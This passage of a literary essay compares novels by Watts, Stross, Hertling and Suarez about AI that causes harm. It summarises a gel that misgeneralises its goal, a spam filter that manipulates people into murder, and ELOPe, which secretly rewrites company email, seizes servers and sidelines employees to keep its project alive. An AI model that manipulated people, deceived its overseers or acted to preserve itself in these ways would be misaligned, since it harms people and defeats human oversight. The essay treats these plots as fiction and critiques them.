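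The gel favors a microbe over the whole living world because the microbe is simpler. The humans work this out too late to stop the explosion, and Lenie Clarke, one of the rifters, escapes to the surface. AI researchers now call this kind of error goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from what its trainers wanted.

The gel consists of living neurons, and according to the Bookclubs reader, Watts tells part of the story from its point of view. He therefore leaves the possibility of consciousness more open than Suarez does with his logic tree. But the gel shows no understanding of what it is deciding. It treats the fate of the living world as another choice between a file and a virus, without noticing that the question has changed.

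Watts adds a second kind of mindless harm in *Maelstrom*, named after the novel's future internet. Programs there copy themselves with small errors, and filters delete most of the copies. Clarke has become a hero to millions of refugees, and copies that happen to carry her name get past the filters more often. If those copies leave 10 per cent more descendants in each generation than copies without the name, and the two groups start out equal in size, the first group will outnumber the second by almost 14,000 to one after 100 generations. The online catalogue entry for *Maelstrom* describes the result as a colony of programs that manipulates the real world in Clarke's name "for reasons no human programmed".

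Unlike VIXAL-4, Watts's programs have the generations that evolution needs, and they can favor Clarke without knowing who she is.

### The monster in the boardroom

People in *Maelstrom* still look for someone to hate. In a passage reproduced on BingeBooks' *Maelstrom* page, Patricia Rowan, an executive who played a part in the disaster, talks to Elias Murphy, a technician who works with gels. She thinks he has probably lost someone in the earthquake, and to him "the monster was Patricia Rowan". He starts to say that the trouble came through one gel she had used, but stops before accusing her. Rowan tells herself that no rational being would blame her for taking necessary steps, and reminds him that his side trained the gels.

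Rowan has a point about the gels, since no one wanted them to favor the microbe. But the Authority knew that the bomb would cause an earthquake and accepted the deaths in order to contain βehemoth. Sobol excuses his killings by a similar weighing of deaths, though Rowan has much better evidence that a catastrophe is coming. In the sense used for the other novels, she intends the harm from the earthquake, as a means, but not the harm from the gels.

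Clarke also supplies a human motive. She learns what the Authority did to her and her crew and, in anger, carries the microbe across North America. In the first draft of *Starfish*, she crawled ashore and died. Watts told ActuSF in *Interview Peter Watts VO 2012* (2012) that his publisher thought American readers wouldn't accept such a bleak ending, so she survived. He hadn't originally planned a sequel, so *Maelstrom* has its vengeful heroine partly because of the publisher's guess about the market.

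The concluding novel, *βehemoth*, published in two volumes in 2004 and 2005, has an outright villain in Achilles Desjardins, an official whose job is to contain disasters. He loses the chemically imposed conscience that kept him honest, becomes a sadist and obstructs efforts to end the plague.

*Starfish* can do without a person behind the program because the crew are frightening enough. The Authority has chosen people with histories of abuse and violence, believing they will cope best on the sea floor, and shut them up together in the dark. Kirkus thought these "dark psychological tensions" held the novel together, but also complained of poor organization and drifting points of view. The gel may be partly responsible for the drift. It can't scheme or explain itself, so Watts has to move between the crew, a psychologist and the officials to show what is going wrong.

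### A filter that prevents spam at the source

Stross's *Rule 34* (2011) is a detective story set in a near-future Edinburgh. Liz Kavanaugh, a police inspector in an unfashionable unit that monitors the internet, investigates the grotesque deaths of spammers and other online criminals. According to Curled Up With Good Book's *Rule 34* review, each dies at the "hands" of a household appliance. Adam MacDonald, a researcher on a program called ATHENA, explains the deaths to her.

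The political scientist Henry Farrell (2012), in *Nudge Science Fiction II*, calls ATHENA a "spam filter run amok". It predicts how individual people will behave, which helps it recognize spammers. Killing a spammer stops all of their future messages, so the filter no longer has to block each one. Farrell explains that ATHENA uses its models of people both to choose its targets and to find unstable individuals who could be pushed into killing them. It pushes these individuals by arranging cues and feeding their paranoia.

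Many small interventions can add up to an effective weapon. Suppose each one, such as a misdirected message or a faulty part in a kitchen machine, has a 2 per cent chance of killing the target. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that he has died is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the program did this to 100 spammers, about 33 would die, and the police would see a run of odd accidents. This also gives Stross an excuse for a plot that Kara.Reviews' *Rule 34* page calls "convoluted and driven by coincidence", since the program arranges the coincidences.

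The Daemon's recruits also massacre spammers, but in Suarez's novel the killings are part of Sobol's plan. Stross changed this by giving ATHENA designers who wanted less junk mail and didn't ask for anyone to die.

Reviewers disagree about whether ATHENA has a mind. Gizmodo's reviewer thought the novel's tangle of crime and finance had made the program conscious. Farrell says that it isn't self-aware in the usual sense, and that Stross thinks people aren't self-aware in the way they suppose either, because they often invent reasons for decisions that less conscious parts of the brain have already made. The novelist Rudy Rucker quotes Stross asking, "Perhaps we overestimate consciousness?"

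ATHENA isn't mindless by the test applied to VIXAL-4, whether or not it is conscious. It predicts what particular strangers will do in situations that nobody prepared it for, and it uses those predictions to have people killed. This is a kind of understanding, though ATHENA shows no sign of hatred or fear. Stross is more careful than Harris, because everything ATHENA does to people serves its task, and it does nothing like VIXAL-4's sending of a frightening book. Farrell still thought such precise manipulation was unlikely in reality.

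### A detective with nobody to arrest

Stross uses the police to hold his story together and makes the difficulty of their work part of the subject. An essay on his publisher's website, Orbit Books' *Crime and Punishment* (2011), argues that the legal system grew up around the theory that human beings have free will and commit crimes out of malice. Kavanaugh's job depends on that theory, but the people who kill for ATHENA may be ill or deceived, and the threat of prison cannot deter ATHENA itself, which is a spam filter.

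Most of the malice in the novel comes from the Toymaker, a violent agent of a criminal organization. In Strange Horizons, Alexandra Pierce called him one of the most unpleasant characters she had ever met and noted that his appearances connect the separate storylines. Kara.Reviews describes him as "more than a villain or a minion, less than a mastermind". He gives the reader someone to fear while the software does most of the killing unseen.

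Some readers questioned the Toymaker's part in the solution. One commenter under Farrell's essay couldn't see why ATHENA, a program that hunts criminals, would model its own identity on a psychopath. Another replied that the Toymaker was both a target and a tool. In *Rule 34 and sidestepping superorganisms* (2011), a blogger at First Church of Space Jesus had hoped that the culprit would turn out to be an internet meme, or a "superorganism" made up of many people with no individual in charge. Knowing that Stross had considered the idea, the blogger asks whether he thought it wouldn't make "such a ripping yarn".

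Stross tells the story in the second person, so "you" are the inspector in one chapter and the Toymaker in another. Farrell suspects the narrator is ATHENA. If he is right, the program has been directing the reader throughout, much as it directs its victims.

Pierce thought the second-person narration was clever but disliked reading it. She felt she had no will of her own as a reader, which weakened her interest in the characters. She compared the ending, which introduces a new point of view and doesn't settle who was responsible for the deaths, to "missing a step on stairs". Another review, also headed *Rule 34*, defends the second person because it suits a world that resembles an enormous online game.

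Pierce's disappointment reflects a real drawback of leaving out a human murderer. Readers of a detective story expect to learn who did it, and "the spam filter" is an unsatisfying answer, particularly when the novel ends with the filter fighting crime on its own terms. Farrell was looking forward to a third book that would finish the story, but Wikipedia's *Rule 34 (novel)* page lists the sequel, *The Lambda Functionary*, as cancelled.

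### The project that defended itself

Hertling, a programmer who had worked at Hewlett-Packard, set *Avogadro Corp* (2011) inside a company that closely resembles Google. David Ryan leads the development of ELOPe, the Email Language Optimization Project, which studies a recipient's past correspondence and suggests wording more likely to get the sender what he wants. According to John Walker's review on Fourmilab, it works even on members of the project team, who know that the software has improved the messages they are reading.

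ELOPe also uses so much computing power that the head of Ryan's division threatens to take it off the servers. Ryan can't make it run faster, but he realizes that he needs to persuade people, which is what ELOPe does. In one night he changes the program so that it can read all the company's internal email and silently rewrite it to defend and advance the project.

Soon the project has 5,000 servers taken from other divisions. Employees who look into it lose access to their accounts, set off on pointless errands, or worse. Instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain this, because Ryan has made the project's survival ELOPe's task. He set no limits on how ELOPe could do it, and an inquisitive accountant threatens the project just as a shortage of servers does.

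Ryan is in a similar position to Robert Morris, who meant to break into other people's computers but not to disable them. Ryan means to deceive his managers and is to blame for that from the beginning, but he doesn't want ELOPe to arm itself, which it later does.

On his page about *Avogadro Corp*, Hertling describes an accidentally created AI that pursues "its own agenda", although the agenda began as Ryan's. Walker leaves open whether ELOPe is conscious, and compares it with Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without anyone thinking it was conscious. A program could choose persuasive words without understanding them, by counting which phrases had worked before. But according to Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, ELOPe also has robots guard its machines and writes fake press releases that manipulate other companies and whole countries.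 Those schemes require it to predict what people will do, so at some point, like VIXAL-4, it can no longer be called "mindless".

Howitt, who reviewed the book for a security company's blog, liked that Hertling doesn't try to explain the machine's self-awareness. Hertling concentrates instead on how easily the machine fools employees into working for it, using tricks that security professionals already know from human swindlers. The employees don't realize they are helping it, because each acts on an email that looks like an ordinary instruction from a colleague.

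The investigator is Gene Keyes, who distrusts computers and keeps heaps of paper because "paper doesn't change". ELOPe can alter any message on the company's servers but not a page that Keyes printed last month, so he finds one discrepancy after another during the Christmas shutdown. The other novels also raise the problem of how anyone could catch software that controls the records, and his printouts are a neat solution.

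Neither Howitt nor Walker thought the lack of a human villain hurt the book. Walker found it gripping and admired Hertling for making a takeover by email plausible. Warwick, in *A cautionary tale about artificial intelligence*, gave it four stars out of five. ELOPe itself serves as the villain. Howitt describes the later chapters as an espionage thriller in which Ryan's team tries to shut the program down, and he groups it with HAL and the AI of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* as an antagonist. Hertling's page includes an endorsement claiming that HAL "is a kitten compared to ELOPe".

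According to Fourmilab's review of the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, ELOPe has become largely benign, and the harm starts with human criminals. Russian gangsters threaten a teenager, Leon Tsarev, until he writes a virus to rebuild their network of hijacked computers. He designs it to evolve and to absorb useful code from the systems it infects. By the time he wakes up, it has stopped telephones, vehicles and fire engines, which neither he nor the gangsters wanted. This is a better example of unintended failure than anything in the first book, until the virus becomes conscious too.

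### Drones without a flag

Suarez approached the problem from the opposite side in *Kill Decision* (2012). According to the Long Now Foundation's page *Daniel Suarez, Alexander Rose on Drones and Robots* (2012), Linda McKinney, a scientist who studies weaver ants, joins a Special Operations soldier after "unknown forces" steal her research and use it to run swarms of autonomous weapons. The drones work like an ant colony, which can attack an intruder without any ant understanding the battle because each ant responds to a few signals from its neighbors.

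The drones in *Kill Decision* are as mindless as any program in these novels, but they work as intended. Somebody built them to kill and chose where to send them. A wrecked drone doesn't reveal who that was, and a country under attack can't retaliate against an unknown owner. In a 2013 TED talk, Suarez warned that such weapons could make war anonymous. Sobol keeps explaining himself after death, whereas the drones' owners are alive and careful to leave no message. The culprit exists but is unknown to the characters, which gives McKinney and the soldier a mystery to pursue.

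### Who went further?

Watts went furthest beyond Brunner, Suarez and Harris, by having people train the software rather than write it. Brunner's worms do what their authors want, and so does the Daemon in Suarez's published version. VIXAL-4 goes against its maker's wishes, but only by scheming. The gel in *Starfish* neither follows an author's orders nor schemes. Its trainers rewarded right answers, but it learned to give them for the wrong reason, and the authorities then gave it a decision in which the reason mattered.

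Watts also holds people responsible without pretending that they planned everything. Rowan can fairly be blamed for trusting a gel that nobody understood, and for the earthquake. But Watts couldn't build a story on the gel alone, and as the sequence went on, he relied more and more on Clarke's revenge and then on Desjardins's cruelty.

Twenty years earlier, Hogan had imagined an accident with no executive to blame and no victim taking revenge, but he used it only to introduce a larger plot. The ridge accident on the Moon would make a poor full-length thriller, because the crew survives and the engineers know within a day what happened. Stross sustained a killing program with no human master for a whole novel, which Hogan didn't attempt, though Stross had to make the program good at judging people. Hertling's ELOPe is the closest to VIXAL-4, and Hertling improves on Harris chiefly at the beginning,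 where the catastrophe starts with a tired programmer who wants to save his project.
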